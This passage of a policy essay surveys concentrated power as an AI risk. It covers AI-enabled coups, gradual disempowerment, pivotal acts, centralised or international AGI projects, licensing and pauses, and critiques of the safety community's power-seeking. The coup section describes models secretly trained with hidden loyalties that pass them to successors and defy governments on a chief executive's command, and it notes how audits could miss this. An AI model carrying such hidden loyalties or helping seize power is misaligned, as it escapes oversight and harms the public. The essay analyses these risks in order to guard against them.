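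The ballot measures are better evidence of what voters think, because voters were deciding about data centres directly. But they are a biased sample, since they mostly reach the ballot where opponents have organised. A person may also vote against a data centre because of noise, water or electricity bills and have no opinion about superintelligence. The exit poll has a similar weakness, because it asked about AI and data centres together.

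The results do show that the industry's spending could not save its chosen candidates in a bad year for their party, and that politicians can attack AI companies and win. Whatever caused the results, they may change what members of Congress dare to do. According to Stan, Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. Unless he changes his mind, a federal safety law will need the votes of many Republicans, and most of the Republicans Public First backed for Congress lost.

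## How concentrated human power became a recognised AI risk

Many of the unions and voters who turned against AI companies in 2026 already distrusted concentrated power. The AI safety community took longer to treat it as a danger separate from loss of control. OpenAI's founders argued about concentrated power from the start, but it didn't become a research subject with its own papers, career advice and grants until around 2025.

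### From the founders' emails to lasting totalitarianism

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. A month later he proposed a laboratory that would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". A future in which many people held this power seemed safest to him. But the emails, collected in *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*, show that he wanted to share the benefits much more widely than the decision-making. Under his plan, a foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, but where the right use wasn't obvious, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz.

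OpenAI's founders mainly feared DeepMind. Musk wrote in 2016 that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. In Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a countervailing force to Google*, Daniel Kokotajlo similarly says the founders did not trust Demis Hassabis with so much power and wanted a rival that would spread it.

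By 2017 OpenAI's founders were worried about each other's ambitions. OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computing power, and Musk agreed that it should set up a for-profit company. OpenAI (2024) says he demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive. That September Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told him that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as Futurism's *The goal of OpenAI is to make the future good* reports. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. They wrote that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk himself feared Hassabis might create, so it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator. They also asked Altman how AGI connected to his political goals.

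OpenAI published its account while Musk was suing it, so it had a reason to make its refusal look principled. But Sutskever and Brockman wrote their email to colleagues seven years earlier, so the email is good evidence that some founders already thought the ownership of an AI company could affect who ruled.

In April 2018, two months after Musk left the board, OpenAI published a charter. In it, OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". The charter did not define "unduly" or give any outsider the right to enforce the promise.

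Other writers had been asking how long a tyranny could last. In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan wrote a chapter on totalitarianism for a book on global catastrophes that Nick Bostrom co-edited. Caplan argued that totalitarian regimes had weakened because new leaders lacked their predecessors' zeal and because their subjects could see freer, richer countries abroad. Under a world government there would be no other countries to see, and new technology might solve the problem of succession. He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand.

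Human dictators die, and their successors reinterpret their wishes. In 2022 Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explained how AI could solve that problem. A computer can store a ruler's aims and copy them without error, and AI systems that hold those aims could staff the whole government. They thought such a regime could plausibly survive for millions of years. They wrote less about how somebody could establish one or who could prevent it.

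### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar took up those questions in April 2025 in *AI-enabled coups*. They considered the risk of such coups about as important as that of an AI takeover, but more neglected. Davidson has pointed out that the two scenarios are nearly the same. In both, somebody builds superhuman AI, which seizes power either for itself or for the small group that controls it.

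The most direct route to concentrated power is for a head of state to replace soldiers and officials, who might refuse orders, with AI systems that won't. The leader wouldn't have to automate the whole army. Coups depend heavily on expectations, because soldiers hesitate to fight for a side they think has lost. Hadshar's profile of the problem for 80,000 Hours notes that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and only ten soldiers carried out the Ghanaian coup of 1981. A small force of drones might therefore be enough if the plotters could convince everyone else that they had won.

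Armies usually buy new technology slowly, which might give others time to object. But in her 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar says a slow military won't have learned how to vet AI systems, so it would be unprepared if fear of a rival suddenly made it hurry.

A plotter could also hide the loyalty. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company secretly trains a model to serve him, and the company uses it to help build the next one. Each model passes on its loyalty to its successor. Years later the company sells a descendant to the army, where it behaves normally until the chief executive tells it to ignore the government's orders. Researchers have already trained models with hidden aims, although these were basic and easy to detect.

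Auditors might find a hidden loyalty in a model's training data, behaviour or internal workings. If each audit had a 70% chance of finding it, three independent audits would all miss it only 2.7% of the time. But if one company is far ahead, the only AI capable of examining its models may be its own. The audits would then share blind spots, and the chance that all three miss the loyalty could stay near 30%.

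The plotters' advantage might simply be better AI than anyone else has. Companies already use some models without releasing them. If AI research is automated, the leading company could pull much further ahead, and it would have good safety reasons to restrict access to its most dangerous systems. A few executives or officials could then use millions of AI workers for planning, persuasion and hacking, while courts, legislators and rival companies had only weaker systems. Hadshar proposes giving auditors and legislators access to the best systems, even when releasing them to everyone would be unsafe.

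### Economic dominance and public understanding

Hadshar first wrote her profile for 80,000 Hours about coups alone. She told the organisation she broadened it partly because she had come to care more about other routes to power. She also thought "coups" was too "spicy" a word for a problem that people of every political view should be able to oppose. She and Davidson still disagree about how central seizures of power are. Hadshar thinks they may come at the end of a long process that has already changed most institutions, by which time today's safeguards against coups would no longer matter.

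Wealth is another route to concentrated power. Competition would limit what companies like Mechanize could charge for AI workers, but a monopolist could collect a large part of what the world spends on human labour, which is roughly half of world output. By comparison, Walmart, the company with the highest revenue, takes in the equivalent of about 0.6% of world output.

A country might even outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose a country with a quarter of the world economy used AI to grow by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%. It would pass half of world output in just under five years and reach 99% in about 25. These growth rates are invented, and the later stage would be hard to achieve because, as 80,000 Hours points out, the country would have to give up profitable trade and keep its technology from spreading for many years. Its leaders would also have to accept the risk of a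 faction at home copying their method.

Most citizens could lose their influence well before that. Some governments funded mainly by oil need little tax from their people and largely ignore their wishes. By Hadshar's rough figures, oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway is a healthy democracy, perhaps because it had strong institutions before it found oil, or perhaps because 70% of its revenue comes from elsewhere. The first explanation is encouraging for today's democracies, but if the second is right, they would be in trouble once nearly all their revenue came from AI.

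People could organise against these changes if they understood them in time, but Hadshar fears that AI will interfere with that understanding. A company's AI advisers might favour its interests, either because it trained them to or because nobody checked. Events could also move too quickly for anyone without the best AI to follow. Her interviewer objected that most people still get their news from mainstream sources and resist false claims better than pessimists expect. Hadshar accepted that AI might improve public knowledge, for example through cheap fact-checking. But she expects people to rely increasingly on AI to filter information, and she worries especially about journalists and judges, who need to notice abuses before the public does. She admits that little research exists on this route, and the argument is still more a list of possibilities than a forecast.

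### Disempowerment that nobody plans

These changes could also happen without anyone wanting them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could permanently lose power through a long series of ordinary decisions, even if no AI system ever plotted to take over.

Their argument resembles Stead and Hobbs's point that rulers have always needed ordinary people, but it covers economies and cultures as well as states. All three serve human wishes fairly well at present, partly because none can function without people. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and that pay for labour has made up about 60% for over a century.

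Competition would speed up this process. A firm that keeps people in charge of its investments may lose customers to a firm whose AI decides faster and more cheaply. The winning firm can spend some of its profits lobbying for rules that favour automation, which makes it richer still. Anyone who resists automation is likely to lose money or influence to someone who doesn't.

People might not notice the danger for years. Kulveit and colleagues expect that wages could rise at first and collapse only shortly before automation was complete. Even then, people might stay rich through investments or welfare payments while directing a shrinking share of the economy, which the researchers call relative disempowerment. In the worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to buy necessities.

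The same could happen to culture. AI can provide endless patience and affection, so people may turn to it for friendship and advice as well as entertainment. Harmful ideologies have always needed enough living followers to survive, which limited the damage they could do, but an ideology that AI systems spread among themselves would not have that limit.

Obedient AI systems would not prevent this either. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. The routes to disempowerment overlap, but a safeguard against one may do little to prevent another.

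| Route | Does anyone have to plan it? | Who may end up with power | A possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled coup | Yes | A leader or small group | Audits for hidden loyalties |
| Economic dominance | No, though owners may pursue it | The owners of the best AI, or their government | Wider access to AI and computing power |
| Interference with public understanding | No, though it can be deliberate | Whoever has the best information | Openness about what AI companies build |
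| Gradual disempowerment | No | A few people, AI systems or nobody in particular | Measuring and protecting human influence |

Researchers disagree on where to draw the lines. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual disempowerment as an unintended form of loss of control. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that people who work on gradual disempowerment find her focus on human rulers arbitrary. She partly agrees, and says she separated out human power only to make the subject easier to analyse.

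Some critics think the gradual scenarios leave out politics. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that these scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down. He expects people to react to what they believe is coming, as bank customers rush to withdraw their money when they fear a collapse. Fear of AI could cause strikes, new laws or serious conflict long before AI could replace everyone.

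The votes against data centres in November 2026 fit his account better than one in which the public drifts into powerlessness. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to overcome it. Whether resistance succeeds therefore depends largely on timing. Hadshar notes that if AI automates office work first, manual workers might become more valuable for a while and could demand lasting safeguards before they lose the power to strike.

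### An elected president and a company richer than its state

Suppose an elected president orders a government agency to freeze critics' bank accounts, and a court rules the order illegal. Many human officials may refuse to break the law, but AI systems trained to obey the president would keep the accounts frozen. The president could also pretend to comply while using AI to draft a slightly different order every day, each of which would take judges weeks to rule on.

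This isn't yet extreme power concentration by Stead and Hobbs's definition, because most people still have a vote and the next president could reverse the policy. But it removes a check that the election did not authorise the president to remove. If the president used the same systems to silence the opposition or cancel the next election, the country would be close to a dictatorship without a coup on any particular day. 80,000 Hours calls the line between democratic decline and a coup by a head of government "blurry and political".

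Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI and his colleagues have proposed training AI systems to follow the law. Such a system would refuse to freeze the accounts once a court had ruled the freeze illegal. It would have more trouble if the president's lawyers said the ruling did not apply, so its designers would have to decide in advance whose reading of the law it should accept. A demand for "any lawful use", like the Pentagon's, leaves that question open.

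The second case comes from an invented scenario in Hadshar's profile. In 2029 a company called Apex AI automates AI research. Fearing China, the US government puts all American AI development under a secret council. Apex gets three of the council's nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president then proposes to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the computing power used for American AI. The council's economic models, which run on Apex's technology, predict economic collapse and a Chinese victory, and the president drops the proposal.

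Elections continue in this story and Apex never needs an army, but this is still a case of concentrated human power because a few executives have gained power that the elected government cannot check. Companies sometimes win arguments with presidents in ordinary politics, so the government must also have lost any realistic way to refuse. Here it cannot refuse because it has no independent advice and no other large source of revenue. If Apex's executives no longer understood their systems' advice and simply approved it, the same events would be closer to gradual disempowerment, though outsiders might find it very hard to tell the difference.

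### Whether loss of control should come first

Many safety researchers would address loss of control over AI before the risk that people use AI to run a dictatorship. They reason that nobody can do so with an AI that will not obey, and that extinction is permanent, whereas every past dictatorship that seemed secure could still fall.

Hadshar answers that so few people work on power concentration that it could be a hundredth as important and still be worth a newcomer's time. Suppose 3,000 people work on loss of control and 30 on power concentration, and doubling either group would remove the same fraction of its problem. One more person would then remove a hundred times as large a fraction of power concentration as of loss of control. The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that both problems are about equally easy to reduce, and 80,000 Hours admits that nobody yet knows what works against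 power concentration.

Hadshar also says that an AI takeover might not kill everyone, and that survivors under AI rule may be in much the same position as people under a human dictator. She is sceptical of claims that either kind of rule would last for ever, but thinks a tyranny of ten or a hundred years would be bad enough to be worth preventing.

A stronger reply is that an attempted coup could cause a loss of control over AI. As one reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out, plotters would have to trust AI to seize power, and they could not easily use other people to keep it in check. If the AI had aims of its own, the plotters would have removed its main obstacles. Researchers who care only about AI takeover therefore have a reason to work against coups too.

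### Whether the risk is just ordinary politics

A sceptic can reasonably ask why AI needs a separate field, since rich people and companies have long sought political influence and earlier machines also shifted wealth to their owners. Democracies already have laws against monopolies and corruption, and they give the vote to retired and unemployed people who produce nothing for the market.

Hadshar agrees with much of this. She told 80,000 Hours that if AI stopped improving, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range. Her case depends on AI doing most or all human work. Today a billionaire who wants a vast workforce has to find, persuade and organise people, some of whom will refuse work they find abhorrent. With enough computing power, the same billionaire could copy an obedient AI worker millions of times, and laws against monopolies wouldn't reveal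 whether those workers had a hidden loyalty.

The sceptic's argument is more convincing about wealth than about coups. Governments know how to tax rich companies, and Hadshar expects them to redistribute some of the gains from AI. But she worries that people who live on government payments have no labour to withhold if the government mistreats them.

Hadshar argues that allies against extreme concentration of power may be hard to find, even though almost everyone, including most billionaires, would lose from it. Extinction is also against everyone's interests, yet the powerful have not united to prevent it. They may be distracted by wars or job losses, unable to see secret deals, or willing to give up their political power for a great deal of money.

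One reader of Hadshar's *New 80k problem profile*, her announcement on the effective altruism forum, was more optimistic. The reader argued that a ruler with the resources of whole galaxies would soon run out of things to want for himself, so even slight generosity could give everyone a good life. Relying on that generosity is risky, since rich countries could already prevent a great deal of hunger cheaply and often don't. Even if the reader is right, people would live comfortably but have no say in their future, which falls short of broad human empowerment.

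### Whether the work could backfire

Detailed research on how to stage an AI-enabled coup might help somebody stage one. Public warnings could also prompt rivals to try to seize power before each other. Because of these dangers, Hadshar advises researchers to keep public descriptions of possible plots abstract, avoid inflammatory language and concentrate on safeguards that would be hard to misuse.

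Some measures may only move the danger from one group to another. Government supervision makes it harder for a company to seize power but can make it easier for officials. Even an audit for hidden loyalties could have this effect. A well-meaning company might have hidden a way to disable its systems if a president used them for a coup, and the audit would remove it. But a secret switch controlled by a few executives is also dangerous, so the example is more a reason to supervise the government as well than a reason to drop the audit.

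Researchers who fear that a chief executive will seize power may therefore favour measures that worry those who fear the same of a head of state. Hadshar prefers measures that help against both, especially openness about who is using which AI systems and with how much computing power. Someone plotting to seize power would gain less from this openness than from most other measures, although some details of AI systems would have to stay secret for security reasons.

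### Whether a ban on superintelligence would be simpler

Another reader of *New 80k problem profile* complained that it left out the best idea, banning superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. Such a ban would stop any one company from gaining an overwhelming lead through superintelligence, without anyone having to predict which executive or politician might abuse that lead.

Hadshar replied that dangerous concentrations of power may not require superintelligence. A president who wanted an obedient army would only need AI that could do soldiers' and officials' jobs. To prevent that, governments might have to ban human-level AI too, and perhaps stop AI development quite soon. A ban on superintelligence alone would therefore be incomplete, but that isn't a good reason to leave it out. A government could ban superintelligence and also require audits and law-following systems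 for the AI it already uses.

### Priority, advice and funding

80,000 Hours labels extreme power concentration a "highest priority" problem but still ranks takeover by power-seeking AI first. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, commenting on *New 80k problem profile*, called the risk equal to or greater than that of AI takeover and was no longer sure that the community had been right to concentrate on misaligned AI.

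Despite the high ranking, 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, because the field is so new and bad plans could do harm. For those who are well placed to help, it says this work is quite likely to be their best option. It suggests several kinds of work:

- training AI systems to follow the law
- checking models for hidden loyalties and protecting them from tampering
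- building AI tools that help people reason and coordinate
- designing policies that spread access to AI and protect whistleblowers

Hadshar adds that the work suits people who can think strategically about what they publish, and that it may not suit researchers who need to write freely about every idea.

The profile reported that a few dozen people at a handful of organisations were working on the problem, and even fewer were doing so full time. In September 2025 it identified only one public grant programme, worth $4 million, apparently the one the Future of Life Institute had announced the year before. It said more money was available privately. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, has since invited proposals on extreme power concentration. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker offered to consider funding people who wanted to move into the field, and hoped that ten times as many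 people would be doing useful work on it by 2027.

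## Whether safety measures themselves concentrate power

Several measures that would reduce the risk of losing control of AI would also leave fewer people in charge of it. An official with the power to block a dangerous model could also block a rival's model, and a government that merges all AI companies into one project ends the race between them by removing the competition. People who mainly fear loss of control often accept this tradeoff, while those who mainly fear power concentration may see such a measure as the danger they want to prevent.

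### Pivotal acts

The most extreme plan of this kind is also one of the oldest. In a "pivotal act", one project builds a safe and very powerful AI and uses it to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one. The 2015 Arbital article that introduced the term defined it more strictly. As *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* explains, the act must still make a large positive difference a billion years later, so delaying unsafe AI by a few years does not count by itself. Copying human researchers into computers, where they could work on alignment for centuries without hurrying, might count.

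Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin*, published in June 2022, that somebody would have to carry out a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop every other developer from destroying the world with AI. He expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be too. If the leader held back, or built only a weak and harmless system, one of the others would cause the disaster a little later. His usual example of a pivotal act was to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which developers train AI, by sending tiny machines to hunt them down. He did not advocate this, and meant it only to show roughly how much power the task would take. He added that an AI able to do it could not be kept safe merely by making it weak.

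Andrew Critch had objected to such plans two months earlier in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first company with safe AGI should shut down its rivals by force. He argued that the intention alone would do harm, years before anyone could act on it. The company would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy. Other institutions would distrust it, and as it grew its staff would distrust each other. Rivals who heard about the plan from former employees would fear for their property and even their lives, so they would race harder. If the company still built safe AGI first, its staff would feel pressure to act before anyone could stop them. Hendrycks and colleagues later expected governments to react in much the same way, by sabotaging any project that came close to superintelligence.

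Critch agreed that an unsafe project could follow a safe one, but not that the safe project had to deal with it alone. Its staff could show influential outsiders what their AI could do, and those outsiders could then help regulate the technology. He even supported developing ways to destroy runaway AI hardware in an emergency, as long as AI companies were not the ones planning to use them. Readers replied that "humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that people who favour pivotal acts are simply more pessimistic about persuading governments. One challenged him to get governments to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, which ought to be far easier.

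In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch then proposed that many states and companies should each carry out part of the change. His example was a network of devices that would use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers that seemed to be running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would run the network, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He thought Critch's plan sounded less frightening only because it was vaguer.

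Yudkowsky was right that many countries could build such a network and still leave a few people in control of it. But Critch's process has a safeguard that a secret project lacks, because each country would have to agree to take part and could withdraw if the others seemed to be taking control.

### A single national project

Critch was relieved that the leading AI companies did not seem to want a pivotal act. But a government project could gain similar power, without planning to attack anyone, by bringing together a country's best researchers and most of its computing power.

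Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined this possibility in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A single project would remove the pressure on Western companies to neglect safety to keep up with each other, but they thought regulation could reduce that pressure too. They also thought competition has some benefits for safety, because companies look for flaws in each other's systems and want to seem more responsible than their rivals.

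The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling computing power might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause at the most dangerous moment. But China might respond by merging its own projects or trying harder to steal American models. Politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it hard to slow down.

Hadshar and Davidson were more confident about who would gain power. The project's leaders would command far more resources than any one company does today, and the president would have more control over those leaders. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. The public would probably get less use of advanced AI, since no competitor would be trying to sell it to them.

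The government could offset some of this by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them. It could also forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) also proposes internal auditors, a team that estimates the chance of catastrophe separately from the people managing the risks, and a plan for responding to attempts by insiders to seize power.

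Such checks are weaker than competition because the people they restrain might be able to remove them. A company with competitors loses customers if it stops selling good products, but a project with no rivals can change its policy and carry on. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, if AI improves quickly enough, the first project to build AGI could decide by itself whether to give power back to others. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess was that centralising would probably do more harm than good, but they were very uncertain and thought nobody should be very confident that it would be good.

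*AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single AI project, acknowledges that having many developers may make it harder to agree on high safety standards. Choosing between one project and several therefore means weighing the risk of concentrated power against the risk of lower safety standards.

### How bad a power grab would have to be

As an example with invented figures, suppose that if there are several AI projects, the chance of losing control of AI is 10% and the chance that a small group uses AI to seize power is 2%. Merging the projects lowers the chance of losing control to 6% but raises the chance of a power grab to 7%.

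Let the harm from a loss of control be 1 and the harm from a power grab be *h*. The expected harm is then:

- with several projects, 0.10 + 0.02*h*
- with one project, 0.06 + 0.07*h*

The two policies tie when 0.04 = 0.05*h*, which gives *h* = 0.8. Anyone who thinks a power grab would be more than 80% as bad as a loss of control should therefore prefer several projects to one.

People who expect a loss of control to kill everyone may put *h* well below 0.8, and those who expect AI to make a dictatorship permanent may put it higher.

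The probabilities matter just as much, and changing one of them can reverse the answer.

| Invented assumption | Loss of control, several projects → one | Power grab, several projects → one | Value of *h* at which the policies tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% → 6% | 2% → 7% | 0.8 |
| Merging barely improves safety | 10% → 9% | 2% → 7% | 0.2 |
| Checks on the project work well | 10% → 6% | 2% → 4% | 2 |
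| Merging speeds up the race with China | 10% → 11% | 2% → 7% | None; several projects are always better |

Hadshar and Davidson would probably choose something like the second or fourth row, since they doubted that merging projects would make an AI takeover much less likely. A supporter of a single project has to argue that its checks would hold, as in the third row. The two dangers are also connected, because AI that reliably obeys its owners is more useful for a power grab.

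### An international project

William MacAskill tried to design stronger checks in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He modelled the project on Intelsat, the organisation that countries created to run communications satellites. The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban anyone outside the project from training the most advanced models, and the project would pay one or more companies to develop AGI.

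The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing the values it should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision but could not make one alone. MacAskill gave it this much power because he thought it would refuse to join otherwise.

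He also wanted physical safeguards in case the American government ignored the rules. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the centres down. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founding countries, so nobody could run the model unless six countries agreed. These safeguards would restrain the United States much more than a promise would. However, the technology for dividing the weights may not be ready in time, and American officials would physically control the centres on American soil.

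The project would take power from companies and from any government that hoped to build AGI alone, and give it to a small group of mostly rich countries. MacAskill admitted this was unjust to most of the world. He proposed that countries agreeing not to train the most advanced models should receive a share of the project's equity, cheap access to AI and a promise that members would not use AI against their sovereignty. He tentatively preferred the plan to its alternatives, although he worried about bureaucracy and concentrated power. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* suggests leaving development to regulated companies whose shares people around the world can buy. That would spread the profits more widely, but people with no savings would still have little say.

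### Licensing and limits on open models

Governments can also regulate AI without running a project. Under a licensing system, companies would need official permission to train or release the most powerful models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September 2026 draft of a Senate bill with a similar power. The draft would also have imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws.

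Such a law gives federal officials power over companies and, by overriding state laws, over the states too. If the officials became too friendly with the industry, no state could step in. Congress could reduce this danger by leaving state laws in place, publishing the tests a model must pass and letting developers appeal to a court. But the courts may be a weak check when officials cite national security, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Pentagon.

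In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026), Ben Lorica, who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely, says some proposals seem practical in principle, such as requiring companies to evaluate their internal models before using them to develop new ones. But he asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model is safe enough. Ngo has pointed out that most such proposals would make AI safety people the judges, directly or indirectly.

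Licensing can also help the companies it restrains. A company with $20 billion in revenue can easily comply with a rule that costs $20 million a year, but a company with $20 million in revenue can't. Bolt (2026) makes this objection from the right in *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly*. Lawmakers can answer much of the objection by applying the rules only to the most expensive models, which small companies can't afford to train.

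Limits on open models affect competition more directly. If nobody may publish the weights of a powerful model, everyone but its owner has to use it on the owner's terms. The owner can raise the price, refuse a customer or prevent researchers from studying the model. A law could reduce this control by guaranteeing independent researchers access and allowing the release of older models once they no longer add much danger.

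Matthew Petti, writing in Reason, thinks safety advocates and industry leaders are working together to keep AI "in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly". He argues that banning uncontrolled research would prevent the public from understanding how far AI has advanced and from building defences against its harmful uses. His main example is *AI 2027*. He finds even its happier ending dystopian. In that ending, the US government puts all the AI companies under presidential control, and a benevolent AI eventually runs a world government.

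His complaint applies much better to a single project than to licensing, which can leave many companies competing. Describing a scenario also doesn't necessarily mean recommending it. But he is right that outsiders need capable models to find flaws and build defences, and safety advocates who want to restrict open models should explain how outsiders would get them.

### A pause and Aguirre's answer

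A pause in AI development could concentrate power even if it stopped everyone at once. The companies that were ahead when it began would keep the best models and go on earning money from them. The governments that enforced it would also need the authority to inspect data centres and track advanced chips. If they exempted their own armed forces, the pause would move the most powerful AI from companies to states.

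Lawmakers could offset this by including military projects and requiring a regular vote to renew the pause. They would also need to define clearly what they were pausing. Lorica asks whether a ban on self-improving AI would cover an AI agent that improves a company's training software, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. An official who can decide such questions case by case has a great deal of power over the industry.

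Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, argues that restraint in AI development is compatible with dispersed power. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes banning AI that combines high autonomy, broad abilities and superhuman skill. He reasons that a company or government that controlled such a system would gain its power, while a system nobody controlled would hold that power itself. He therefore considers the ban the most important step against both power concentration and loss of control.

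Aguirre would still allow many other kinds of AI, including narrow systems that are better than people at one task. He accepts that cures for some diseases would take longer. He also supports strict limits on open models, because users can remove their safeguards. He doubts that open models would disperse power much, since Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite free alternatives.

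His own ways of spreading power are mostly economic and institutional:

- Governments and nonprofits could develop AI for the public.
- AI companies could pay the people whose data they use.
- A public fund could own shares in the companies and pay dividends to citizens.
- Everyone could have an AI assistant with a legal duty to put its user's interests before its maker's.

Aguirre shows that a person can consistently want both restraint and dispersed power. None of his four measures requires superintelligence, and several would make sense without a ban. But somebody would still have to enforce the ban, and a dividend gives citizens money but no control over the enforcers. His plan needs the same limits on inspectors and officials as any other pause. He also expects powerful companies to resist the measures that would spread their wealth.

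### Ngo's warning about seeking power

Even a carefully designed rule can look like a power grab to those who don't trust the people who wrote it. Richard Ngo wrote about this problem in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (July 2024), where he made three claims.

Ngo began by claiming that the AI safety community is structurally power-seeking. He said its members raise money, seek political influence, try to control how developers shape AI's values, favor people who share their concerns when hiring and making grants, and try to stop others from releasing research or model weights. He attributed this to members caring unusually strongly about results, thinking nobody else will act in time, and concentrating on winning over a small elite with similar motives.

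Ngo next claimed that the world defends itself strongly against anyone who gathers power. His examples were public criticism of developers who kept their models closed, attacks on billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial news stories about AI safety, the question of "whose values" AI would follow, and the accelerationist movement for open models. People often ignore the stated reasons for a policy and look at who would gain power from it. Ngo thought this was sensible, because people who want power can usually find a good reason for having it.

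Finally, he claimed that strategies based on gaining power would become riskier. Someone who invests in AI early may gain enormous influence if the technology becomes as important as they expect, but the prospect of that influence will also attract people who are extremely good at winning power struggles. Safety advocates had helped found three leading AI companies while few others cared about controlling AI, and they could not expect such weak competition again.

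Ngo advised the community to work on legitimacy by informing the public and creating ways to stop anyone from gaining too much power. He also thought it should care more about whether decision-makers are competent than whether they already worry about AI, because competent people will take the dangers seriously as these become more obvious. In a later addition, he warned against believing that it is your job to "ensure" a good outcome. He argued that people who believe this try to control anyone who might spoil their plan. The resistance this provokes makes them more worried, so they seek even more control.

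### Replies to Ngo

Readers' most pointed complaint was that Ngo had criticised others for seeking power while working at OpenAI, which was trying to gain far more of it. One compared him to a tobacco company employee advising anti-smoking campaigners, and said the advice might be good but the employee should at least mention the job. Ngo added a disclaimer and a remark that AI companies are strongly power-seeking too.

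The readers had found a real gap in Ngo's argument, though his job doesn't make it wrong. Much of what he called power-seeking was an attempt to restrain companies like OpenAI. A safety group that wins a law against secret training runs gains influence, but power in society as a whole may become less concentrated. Ngo's term describes only the change in the group's own power, so it can't show whether a particular measure concentrates power overall.

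Other readers thought advocates for any cause behave the same way. One named the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, and the Fabian Society, a British socialist one, and asked whether Ngo was sure they sought power less. Another said nobody would object if a woman who wanted a job in housing policy went to a networking event. Ngo answered that he had compared the community with most advocacy groups, not all, and was describing a pattern of behaviour. Neither side had measured anything. Ngo's warning could still be useful if the community seeks power no more than average, because resistance can defeat an ordinary campaign too.

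Readers also doubted his advice. One joked that Ngo's next post would describe the world's defences against legitimacy, such as public criticism of people who try to persuade the public. Another thought competent officials would not be enough, and that people who properly understood the danger would have to hold power themselves, under constraints. Ngo replied that people who expect disaster tend to overrate plans that put them in charge. His reply is a reason to check such plans carefully, but it doesn't refute them, because someone with that bias could still be right about the danger.

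A later reviewer on LessWrong scored the post zero, arguing that Ngo had underestimated how hard it is to avoid polarisation. The reviewer wrote that Americans are so thoroughly sorted into two camps that any prominent issue will divide them unless the country adopts something like proportional representation. Safety advocates would then have to choose between getting enough attention to pass laws and keeping support in both parties. If so, more tactful campaigning would not have prevented the split. Ngo's advice on legitimacy could still help a law survive a change of government, because the party that opposed the law has less reason to repeal it if it gives their rivals no special control over AI.

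## How donors' and investors' money set limits on allies and subjects

A safety group can act on its views about pauses, open models or conservatives only if somebody pays its staff. For much of the field's history, most of the money has come from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose foundation, Good Ventures, relies on advice from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Donors this large can limit what a field does without giving orders, because people drop projects they expect the only likely funder to refuse.

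### The largest funders

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In September 2026 it expected to commit more than $1 billion for the year, having committed $352 million in August alone.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by a platform that makes grants itself, compares 13 funders. These six expected to give the most in 2026:

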